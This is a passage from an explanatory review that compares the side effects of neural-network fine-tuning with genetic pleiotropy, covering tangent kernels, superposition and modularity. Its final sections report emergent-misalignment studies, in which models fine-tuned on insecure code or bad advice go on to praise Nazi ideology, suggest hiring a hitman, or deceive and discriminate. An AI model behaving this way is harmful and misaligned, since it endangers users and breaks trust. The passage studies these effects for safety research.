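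The parameters in this example move a total distance of √(0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.89. Raising a by 1 and leaving b alone would have had no side effect, but it's a slightly longer move. Gradient descent makes the shortest move that gives the new answer, and that move changes the shared parameter. A penalty on distance from the original parameters would not help, because it would shrink both trait changes in proportion. If it halved the movement, trait 1 would rise by only 0.5 and trait 2 by 0.2.

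Distance is an even worse guide in large networks. Suppose two outputs are each the sum of the same million parameters. To raise the first by 1, gradient descent increases every parameter by a millionth. The total distance is only 0.001, but the second output also rises by 1. To avoid side effects, a training method has to control the direction of the movement as well as its length. Awasthi and colleagues mention existing methods that do this by constraining new updates to reduce interference with earlier tasks.

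The bound weakens with more fine-tuning examples, because the overlap is a minimum over every direction in the tangent space and more examples add directions. A single direction that doesn't affect the evaluation outputs reduces the overlap to zero. In the example, suppose a second fine-tuning output equals a and should rise by 0.8. Gradient descent ends with the same parameters as before, and trait 2 still rises by 0.4. But the tangent space now includes the direction in which only a changes, so the bound is zero.

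If the evaluation uses one input with a single output, two fine-tuning examples are enough to make the bound zero. The theorem is therefore most useful when there are few fine-tuning examples and the evaluation inputs are varied. The bound covers only the size of the change, not whether it is harmful, so it can't by itself explain emergent misalignment.

### Testing the bound on small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models, two-layer networks and a small network with one attention layer, the component that lets language models combine information from different words. They generated inputs from two artificial populations, A and B, and pre-trained each model on 5,000 examples from both. They then fine-tuned each model on 8 to 100 examples from A with altered labels, and measured how much its outputs changed on 1,000 inputs from B.

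In one set of experiments, the inputs from each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many dimensions the two subspaces shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the average squared change on B was:

| Model | No shared dimensions | All dimensions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| With attention | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

Spillover rose with the overlap calculated from the models' gradients. In the attention model, a penalty on distance from the pre-trained parameters substantially reduced how far the parameters moved, but spillover was still large when the overlap was large.

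In another set, the researchers gave both populations the same average input and made B more spread out. Spillover grew as B's inputs moved farther from the fine-tuning examples. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the intuition that fine-tuning mainly affects similar inputs. In a linear model, doubling an input doubles the effect of any parameter change, so more widely spread inputs were bound to show larger absolute changes.

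The experiments also used 50 steps of Adam, whereas the theorem assumes plain gradient descent run to completion. The pattern still held, which is encouraging for the general idea, but the constants in the bound do not apply to these models. Awasthi and colleagues say researchers still need to test the explanation on real language models.

### How training on one answer changes another

Language models produce probabilities, so a change in one answer also affects the others through the requirement that they add up to 1. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, take this into account by dividing the effect of a training step on x into three factors:

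change in log-probabilities for q ≈ −η × A(q) × K(q, x) × (predicted − desired probabilities for x)

The last factor is the loss gradient, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) calls the prediction gap. K, the tangent kernel for the scores from which the model calculates its probabilities, measures how similarly the model treats the two inputs. A converts changes in the scores into changes in log-probabilities. It has no counterpart in Lande's equation because traits such as height and weight, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to a fixed total.

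Suppose a network classifies images of handwritten digits and gives a training image of a 4 probabilities of 60 per cent for 4, 30 per cent for 9 and 10 per cent for 0. The prediction gap is −0.4 for 4, 0.3 for 9 and 0.1 for 0. Another image shows a 9 that looks rather like the 4, and the network gives it a 20 per cent chance of being a 4 and a 70 per cent chance of being a 9. If the kernel multiplied by the learning rate is 0.5 for this pair, a training step on the 4 changes these probabilities to about 26 and 64 per cent. For an image with the same starting probabilities but a kernel one-tenth as large, the probability of a 4 would rise only to 20.5 per cent.

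Ren and Sutherland found the same pattern in a real digit classifier. For images of a 4, the trained classifier gave noticeably more probability to 9 than to most other wrong answers. Other such pairs included 5 and 3. This side effect depends on how similar the inputs are for the network, which need not match how similar they look to people.

A language model's answer is a sequence of words or word pieces, so the total effect is a sum over every piece of the training answer. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. Every 25 steps, they measured the probabilities of several kinds of answers to 500 of the questions.

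The preferred answers became steadily more probable. Paraphrases of them, worse answers to the same questions and even unrelated English sentences became slightly more probable at first, then less probable. Scrambled versions of the preferred answers became less probable throughout. Ren and Sutherland explain this as a balance between two effects. Training on an answer raises the scores of similar answers through the kernel, but it also takes probability away from every other answer. As the model learns the training answers, the prediction gap shrinks, so the first effect weakens and the second outweighs it.

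By contrast, the model became more likely to answer a question with the preferred answer to a different training question, because it was training on those answers as well. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why fine-tuned models sometimes invent facts, by using material from the answer to one question in reply to another. This mechanism is plausible, but they tracked the probabilities of whole answers and did not trace particular false statements back to the training data.

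### Side effects of training against an answer

Side effects can be larger when developers train a model to avoid an answer. Developers use direct preference optimization (DPO) to make a preferred answer more probable and a rejected one less probable. Ren and Sutherland found that both could become less probable, along with almost every other answer they tracked, because of what they call the squeezing effect.

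Suppose a model can give four answers, with probabilities of 70, 20, 9 and 1 per cent, and training pushes down the last one. A step with a learning rate of 1 on the four scores reduces that answer's probability to 0.2 per cent. The first answer rises to about 80 per cent, while the second falls to 14 per cent and the third to 6 per cent. The step lowers the rejected answer's score and raises each other answer's score by that answer's own current probability, so the first score rises by 0.7 and the next two by only 0.2 and 0.09. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the first answer's larger increase in score makes its probability rise and the others' fall, even though the first answer was not in the training example.

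In the experiments, the most probable continuation gained probability faster during DPO than the preferred answers had during ordinary fine-tuning. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs.

The explanation also led to a remedy. Ren and Sutherland first trained the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT chose the resulting model's answers over those of a conventionally trained model in 69 per cent of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60 per cent. Before DPO, both had chosen the conventional model's answers slightly more often. Because the remedy was counterintuitive, its success supports the explanation better than a fit to curves the researchers had already seen.

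*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the three-factor formula to over-refusal, in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones. To simplify the calculation, the paper considers only the first word or piece of a word in the reply.

### When the kernel changes

Lande's equation and the training equation both predict a single small change. Predicting a long series of changes from one measurement requires G or K to stay nearly constant.

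G changes over time. According to *Variation in mutational (co)variances*, mutation and drift alter G's orientation unpredictably over tens to hundreds of generations, even without selection. Selection and recombination also change Σ by altering which alleles are common and which occur together. In a network, K changes because the effect of one parameter often depends on the values of others.

Suppose trait 1 = a × b and trait 2 = b, with a starting at 0 and b at 1. Changing b has no effect on trait 1 while a is zero, so the kernel between the two traits is zero. The first step of training on trait 1 raises only a. But once a is positive, raising b also increases trait 1, so later steps change both. After ten steps of increasing trait 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, trait 2 has risen from 1 to 1.47. A kernel measured before training would have predicted no change in trait 2.

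How much this matters in real fine-tuning depends on the task. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 14 classification tasks, using 16 or 64 examples per label. They checked whether a linear approximation captured at least half of the improvement, whether the kernel changed little, and whether a classifier based on the original kernel did nearly as well as fine-tuning. Eight of the tasks consistently met all three conditions.

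With 16 examples per label, the original kernel reached 88.3 per cent accuracy at judging the sentiment of short texts, and fine-tuning reached 89.0 per cent. At sorting questions by type, the kernel reached 56.0 per cent and fine-tuning 80.3 per cent. Malladi and colleagues suspect that a fixed kernel works best if the prompt makes the task resemble pre-training, so that the model has little new to learn. On one news-sorting task, fine-tuning with Adam did not follow the fixed kernel, possibly because the best-performing learning rate was too large, but the kernel classifier still did well.

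Developers can make a fixed kernel more accurate by keeping the model near its starting point. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025) show that an explicit penalty on distance from the pre-trained parameters makes fine-tuning equivalent to learning with the tangent kernel. They also analyse how close the approximation is. The penalty makes side effects easier to predict but doesn't remove them.

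*Fruit of Preterition* proposes that fine-tuning mainly changes how strongly a network responds along the kernel's existing directions, and hardly rotates those directions. It says the rotation is roughly ten thousand times slower than the change in response strength, but cites no measurement for that figure. If the proposal is right, the side effects of fine-tuning would depend largely on associations the network formed in pre-training.

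Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable, which is a weaker assumption than a fixed kernel. They report that it did stay stable in their digit classifier and language models. The spillover theorem has stricter conditions. Ordinary fine-tuning often uses thousands of examples, a loss based on probabilities, and Adam, each of which violates those conditions. Reinforcement learning departs from them even further, because the model's own responses determine what it trains on next.

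## Superposition and entangled representations compared with pleiotropy

The tangent kernel predicts how much training on one input changes the output for another, but it doesn't identify what the two inputs share inside the network. They may share neurons, the units that make up each layer, or directions in a layer's activity. The activity of a layer with two neurons can be plotted as a point on a plane, and a network can represent a feature, such as whether a text is in French, by moving that point in a particular direction. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

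### A toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n features. The network has to compress the list into a layer of m neurons, where m is smaller than n, and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the table W is one feature's direction in the compressed layer h. To read a feature back, the network computes how far h extends along that feature's direction and adds the feature's bias, a constant from the list b. The ReLU function then replaces negative results with zero. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each weighted by its feature's importance.

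In the artificial training data, each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues chose sparse features because most properties are absent from most inputs. Few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King, for example.

Their first example has five features of differing importance and two neurons. When the features are nearly always present, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represents all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the best solution never represents more features than there are neurons.

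An even smaller case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose one neuron has to store two equally important features. The network could store one perfectly and always output the average for the other, or it could store both, with one feature raising the neuron's activity and the other lowering it. The second method is perfect when only one feature is present. When both are present, which is rare if the features are sparse, they partly cancel, so the network misses the weaker one and underestimates the stronger.

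If each feature is present with probability p, the expected loss is p²/3 for sharing the neuron and p/3 − p²/4 for dropping a feature. Sharing is better if p is below about 57 per cent. At 10 per cent, the loss is 0.003 for sharing and 0.031 for dropping a feature. The loss from sharing is so small because errors occur only when both features are present, which happens in one input in 100.

### Five features in two dimensions

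In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If each direction has length 1, the network reads a change along one of them as a change in the others too, by an amount equal to the cosine of the angle. The two neighbours register 0.31 of the change and the two farther features register −0.81 of it. The table shows the readings before the ReLU and with no bias:

| Features present, each with value 1 | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
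|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is present, the ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero without changing the correct one. Removing the readings of 0.31 requires a negative bias, which also lowers the correct reading. Longer directions can compensate for this. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a feature with value 1 is read correctly and the others read zero, but a feature with value 0.5 reads only 0.28. Trained networks end up with a slight negative bias as a compromise.

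The ReLU can't correct the last case. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to one that points towards feature 2, so the network's largest output is for feature 2, which isn't present. In the pentagon experiments by Elhage and colleagues, each feature was present 5 per cent of the time, so about 20 per cent of inputs contained exactly one feature and only 2.3 per cent contained two or more.

The geometry also depends on which features occur together. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, while those that always did got directions at right angles if there was room and neighbouring ones otherwise. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

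### Overlap in language models

Large networks can represent far more features with little overlap, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Liu, Liu and Gore measured this overlap in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), using four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and compared the tokens' directions in the last layer. The average squared overlap was roughly inversely proportional to the model's width.

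For a model 4,096 numbers wide, a typical overlap would be about 1/64, or 0.016, much smaller than the pentagon's 0.31 and 0.81. Small overlaps can still add up. If 100 other features were active with value 1 and their overlaps had random signs, the total interference would typically be about 0.16.

This is good evidence of crowding, since the models have many more tokens than dimensions. It reveals little about which features overlap, because random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Tokens are the easiest features to count, but a behaviour such as warmth probably depends on more abstract ones.

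Other work suggests that the overlaps are far from random. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network like the toy model on real text. The network had to compress and recover a list of which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage. Words that often occurred together got overlapping directions, and the interference between them helped the network recover the list. For example, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle.

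With 200 neurons, words also formed clear clusters by meaning. The clusters were weaker with 800 neurons but became clear again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Researchers had already found similar clusters and circles in real language models, which the original toy model did not explain. The explanation by Prieto and colleagues is plausible, but they tested it on a much simpler network.

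*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which the geometry reflects how concepts are related. The idea is old. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who thought that networks could generalise because related concepts overlapped.

When researchers strengthen one feature inside a language model to steer its output, other features often change as well. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes that earlier work mostly attributed these side effects to random overlap between features, and suggests that they may instead depend on how the features are related in meaning. If so, changing one feature would slightly affect many others and strongly affect a few related ones, a pattern close to modular pleiotropy.

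### Neurons, directions and genes

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features looks like a pleiotropic gene, though the number of features a neuron responds to can depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

Suppose a layer of two neurons represents one feature by the direction (0.71, 0.71) and another by (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. A developer could rotate the layer's activity by 45° and rotate the next layer's weights to match. If no function such as a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, the network would compute the same outputs, but each neuron would respond to only one feature. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses this kind of case, among others, to argue that researchers should distinguish superposition from polysemanticity.

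Biologists can't rotate a genome in this way to turn a pleiotropic gene into two genes with one effect each, because a gene is a physical piece of DNA.

In some layers, neurons are a natural unit of analysis because a function such as a ReLU acts on each one separately. This encourages features to line up with neurons, though they may not. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, produce a singular or plural verb to match the subject. They held all the other neurons at their average activity and checked whether the model still produced the correct form. About 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour, which is about as few units as researchers need when they first train a separate network to split the activity into features.

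Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units when they used the outputs of the same layers, after the weights had mixed the neurons together, as when they used the neurons themselves. They attribute this effect of the choice of axes to the function that acts on each neuron before the mixing.

Neurons in these layers are therefore reasonable candidates for the unit in a claim of pleiotropy. But this experiment counts the neurons that one behaviour depends on, and a test of pleiotropy would count how many behaviours each neuron affects. The same 200 neurons might also help with many other tasks. To find out, researchers would have to disable them and test those tasks, as geneticists do when they knock out a gene.

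A neuron can have thousands of weights, so a training step can change one of its effects and leave others nearly unchanged. Similarly, two alleles of a pleiotropic gene may differ in only one of the gene's functions. Estimating the side effects of such a training step by knocking out the whole neuron would overstate them.

### When overlap causes a collateral change

Suppose another part of the network reads the pentagon's two-neuron layer through a list of weights v, so that its output is v · h. A training step on an example with only feature 1 raises the output for that example by 1. The step moves v along feature 1's direction, because the gradient for v points that way. The output then rises by 0.31 for an input with only feature 2 or 5, and falls by 0.81 for one with only feature 3 or 4. The ReLU removed the negative interference when the network recovered its features, but v reads the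 layer before the ReLU, so the interference remains here.

Suppose the next part reads the five recovered features instead, and the bias has removed all false readings. When only feature 1 is present, only its reading is above zero, so only the weight on that reading has a gradient. The directions still overlap, but the update doesn't use them, so the step has no effect on inputs that contain only other features.

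Training could also move v at right angles to feature 2's direction, which would leave the output for feature 2 unchanged. But if v moves far enough to raise the output for feature 1 by 1, the outputs for features 3 and 4 fall by 1 and 0.62, and the output for feature 5 rises by 0.62. Two weights can't control five outputs independently. A layer with thousands of neurons has room to protect many features at once, but nothing in plain gradient descent favors updates that protect features missing from the training data.

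Sparsity protects less against interference between features during training than when the network processes a single input. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026), which attributes abilities lost in fine-tuning to this interference, points out that two sparse features are very rarely active together. If each is independently present in 5 per cent of inputs, both are present in one input in 400. But updates stay in the weights, so after many steps on inputs with feature 1, the network may respond differently to every later input that contains feature 2, or one input in 20.

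In ordinary training, some examples would contain feature 2, and their gradients would correct the error. Narrow fine-tuning may include no such examples. Overlap therefore produces a collateral change if an update uses the shared direction, later inputs contain the other feature, and nothing in the training data counteracts the change.

### Fractured and entangled representations

A representation is entangled if a network's separate factors can't be changed independently. Superposition instead concerns how feature directions overlap. The pentagon's features overlap, but training can still adjust the network's response to each recovered feature separately. Conversely, two features with directions at right angles are entangled if both depend on one earlier weight and training can change only that weight.

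Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that training a network for a fixed objective tends to produce what they call a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept, and entangled if behaviours that should be separate influence each other. In an entangled image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

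Entanglement spreads a training change too widely, as pleiotropy does, whereas fracture keeps it from spreading far enough, because correcting one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Fracture is more like a duplicated gene whose copies evolve separately.

Kumar and colleagues suspect fracture in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, which they point out could mean that it had a single mechanism for adding or separate mechanisms that all worked.

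They also suggest that superposition probably results from fractured and entangled circuitry. The toy model is evidence against this as a general explanation. Each feature in it has a single direction, but the directions still overlap because that is the best way to store sparse features in a small layer.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues draw their main evidence from Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008 where people bred images. Each image came from its own small network, which calculated each pixel's colour from its position. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose one or more as parents. A program called NEAT then altered or combined the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Nobody set a target, but users discovered thousands of recognisable images, including a skull.

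Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the colour of every pixel by gradient descent. The two networks' images of the skull look identical. Because position is the only input, they could also draw each neuron's activity as an image.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Some neurons correspond to the overall shape of the skull or to its eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of irregular patterns, and its two sides don't match until the output layer, after 12 layers of calculation.

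The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight altered the height of the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. Most changes left a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing any weight produced meaningless distortions. The paper shows selected examples, but the team published the full set.

This test is close to altering one gene and measuring several traits. Like counting features per neuron, it depends on the choice of axes, and the trained network might have had orderly features along other axes. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the test along random directions in weight space. The evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways and the trained network's skull still lost its structure, so a poor choice of axes is unlikely to explain the difference.

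A training step, however, follows the gradient rather than a single weight or a random direction. The gradient may combine changes to many entangled weights so that they alter one feature with fairly little effect on others. A closer test of collateral change would be to train both networks to open the skull's mouth and compare how the rest of the face changes.

### Objections to the comparison

The networks are tiny, and each draws one image. Kumar and colleagues treat the image as a metaphor for everything a language model can do, but a language model learns from far more examples. They accept that a network trained on many skull images might learn that skulls are symmetrical, and they leave that experiment to future work. They expect fracture to persist where data are scarce, such as at the frontiers of science.

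Human choice is a bigger problem for using the study to compare evolution with gradient descent. People tend to like symmetrical images. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull, and later networks inherited it, whereas the trained network had no such history. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, networks that NEAT evolved towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets had many more neurons and connections than the original networks. The lack of a fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

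Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the images instead of people (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). They judged the human-bred images more evocative and varied, and noted that people tended to take bigger leaps between published images and end with sharper ones. Who chooses the images therefore seems to affect what the search discovers, but this comparison concerns the images, not how the networks represent them.

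The network's wiring also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's pattern of connections, gave most of the weights new random values and trained them by gradient descent. The trained network was partly orderly, with many symmetrical patterns. They also trained densely connected networks and repeatedly removed neurons that closely duplicated others, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343.

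Do and colleagues scored these networks by changing each weight slightly, one at a time, and asking an AI model whether the image still showed the same object. Networks pruned by their method passed this test for some weights. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods passed for none, so size alone does not explain the improvement. The score also depended on the number of layers and peaked at a different depth for each image. The score is an imperfect measure of separability because a weight that barely affects the image also passes.

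### Why evolved systems become modular

Evolution towards a fixed goal doesn't reliably produce separable parts either. Biologists call a system modular if its parts work nearly independently. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, simulated evolution almost always ends in non-modular designs, because they are far more numerous and usually perform better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there is nearly always some new connection between the modules that raises fitness.

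Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found a way to prevent this in simulations published in 2005. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* describes how they repeatedly changed the goal but built each new one from the same sub-goals. For example, a network might first have to detect objects on both the left and the right of an image, then an object on either side. The networks evolved a module for each sub-goal, so when the goal changed, only the connections between modules had to change.

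*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that this works only if the goal changes at certain rates, and fails in some kinds of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments change in this way.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, proposed that modularity has a simpler cause, selection for fewer connections. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes their task, in which networks had to recognise objects on the left and right of an eight-pixel artificial retina. Selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks that adapted slowly to new tasks. When Clune and colleagues also selected for fewer connections, the networks became significantly more modular and adapted better, even though the goal stayed the same.

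*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* offers a third explanation, that modules evolve when an organism has to gain new patterns of gene activity while keeping its old ones. Modularity may also evolve without providing a selective advantage. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* lists proposals in which modularity is a side effect of other processes, such as gene duplication.

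Language model training has only loose counterparts to these pressures. Predicting pre-training text requires the same skills in many combinations, as varying goals do, but training mixes these combinations together instead of presenting one goal at a time. Weight decay makes weights smaller but seldom removes a connection. Narrow fine-tuning is the closest counterpart to the fixed goal that destroyed modules in the simulations, but it may not have the same effect on a language model because it is usually short and changes the weights only slightly.

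### Training networks with separable parts

Developers can add such pressures deliberately. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes language models in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. The method resembles the connection cost in the experiment by Clune and colleagues. For simple behaviours, OpenAI found small, disentangled circuits that could perform the behaviour by themselves. These circuits are promising units for testing pleiotropy, but researchers would still have to alter them and measure other behaviours, because a circuit sufficient for one behaviour may also contribute to others.

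Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss rather than the connections. They trained a second network to compress the activity of the first, and penalised the first when its activity was hard to compress. This encourages regularity because regular patterns compress well. In a network trained to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, the hidden patterns became more symmetrical, though the results varied with the random starting weights and the butterfly's small body was slightly less accurate.

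The method also sped up learning on a task with a measurable result. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small network, similar to a language model, on half of the 9,312 division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network took a median of 98,000 steps to solve the other half with weight decay alone, and 8,000 with the fastest version of the new method. This suggests that gradient descent can find more regular representations without human selection or an open-ended search.

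Patterns can be regular without being separable. In one of the butterfly networks, many neurons had nearly the same pattern, so they were easy to compress but didn't give separate control over the wings and the body.

Forcing parts of a network to separate could also make fracture worse. Kumar and colleagues discuss mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many specialised subnetworks. This separation might stop one skill from interfering with another. But if several subnetworks each had to learn arithmetic, correcting one would leave the mistakes in the others.

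## Wide behaviour changes after narrow fine-tuning

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one limited kind of bad example gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Shared parameters and overlapping features make side effects likely, but they don't explain why the side effects of training on one task would resemble one another, as these do.

### The insecure-code experiments

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned the flaws. After training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of similar requests.

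The researchers then asked eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm. About 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Some praised Nazi ideology, and one suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The original model gave no such answers. The rate was about 50 per cent with GPT-4.1, a later model.

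Betley and colleagues ran three controls. In one, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause misalignment. In another, models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misalignment.

The third control, the most informative, used the same insecure code, but the users asked for security flaws and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect probably depends on the intent the answers seem to reveal as well as their content.

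Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later found an exception to this result. GPT-4.1 models from the legitimate-purpose control again showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when the researchers added text resembling the training requests, including a note about legitimate purposes, 7.1 per cent of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same text. For the legitimate-purpose GPT-4o models, the rate was only 0.3 per cent. The legitimate reason therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the effect in GPT-4o, but in GPT-4.1 it confined part of the effect to certain prompts.

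### Low rates and the choice of questions

A critic in an online discussion objected that the 20 per cent figure depends on the eight questions used. On another set that the researchers had fixed in advance, the same GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers 5.7 per cent of the time, compared with 5.2 per cent for the models trained to comply with harmful requests. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, gave misaligned answers only 4 to 5 per cent of the time on either set.

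Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later obtained rates of up to 40 per cent in open models by training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The critic replied that this training data is much closer to the test, since both are advice in English. The researchers answered that the dispute is partly about definitions, and that they see a large jump from recommending the wrong vitamin to recommending a pyramid scheme.

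An experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) partly supports the critic. They rewrote bad medical advice as code with the same content, and insecure code as advice. The code versions produced on average 52.5 per cent less misalignment than the advice versions. Similarity of form therefore accounts for much of the effect, but not all.

Surveys have found that open models differ widely in how much emergent misalignment they show. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to discrimination. The average increase, as a share of the largest possible increase, was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31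 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts changed very little.

The near-zero result may have occurred because the fine-tuning method modified the attention weights in only 16 of that model's 64 layers. Ministral's score is hard to interpret too, because the model also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, and a less capable model can give worse answers without any change in its inclinations.

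Domingues and colleagues also asked the original eight questions. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to these questions, but the discrimination score rose by 0.18. A low rate of misaligned answers to these questions is therefore poor evidence that a model's other behaviour hasn't changed.

Findings also differ on when the effect appears. Betley and colleagues found no good point to stop training, because misalignment and coding performance rose together in the model they followed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that most models learned the task before misalignment appeared, and that stopping early usually avoided misalignment while keeping over 90 per cent of the task performance.

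### Four explanations

| Explanation | Closest idea in genetics | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The bad behaviours occurred together in the data | Hitchhiking | Separating them in the data removes the effect |
| Unrelated behaviours share parameters | Independent pleiotropy | Side effects depend on how similarly the network processes two inputs, and need not be harmful |
| Training changes one trait, which drives the rest | Mediated pleiotropy | Holding that trait constant removes the other changes |
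| Training favours the sort of character who would write such text | No close counterpart | A context that makes the same text innocent removes the effect |

These explanations can be true together. Associations in the pre-training text could have created a representation of a malicious character, and fine-tuning could then strengthen it. In that case, the first explanation would describe where the link came from, the third how it works, and the fourth why these examples activate it.

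The fine-tuning data contained insecure code but no advice about hitmen, which rules out the simplest version of the first explanation. The two could only have occurred together in pre-training.

The legitimate-purpose control counts against the simple explanation that training on insecure code changes political opinions merely because both use the same parameters. If that were so, the same code should have had much the same side effects whatever the user's reason for requesting it. But the control could have weakened the training as well as changed its meaning, because the size of a training step also depends on the gap between the model's predicted probability and the desired 100 per cent. Suppose a model gives a flawed line of code a probability of 10 per cent after an ordinary request and 80 per cent after a request for flawed code. The gaps are 0.9 and 0.2, so with the same tangent kernel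 the ordinary request produces a step 4.5 times as large.

The control also does not separate the other explanations. People who secretly put flaws in code probably write other malicious things more often than teachers who demonstrate flaws, so associations in the pre-training text would produce the same result as an inference about character.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) provides a stronger test of the first explanation. It applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect reversed repeatedly. Associations in a growing body of text would be unlikely to reverse like this. The effect must also depend on how the network represents those associations at the time.

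### One trait that drives the others

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran a rough equivalent of the geneticists' test for mediated pleiotropy (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect advice in each field caused broad misalignment, while correct advice did not.

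The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into features, in this case 2.1 million. They selected the 1,000 features that became most active after the bad training and tested each by adding its direction to the original model's activity. Ten had especially strong effects on misalignment. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text.

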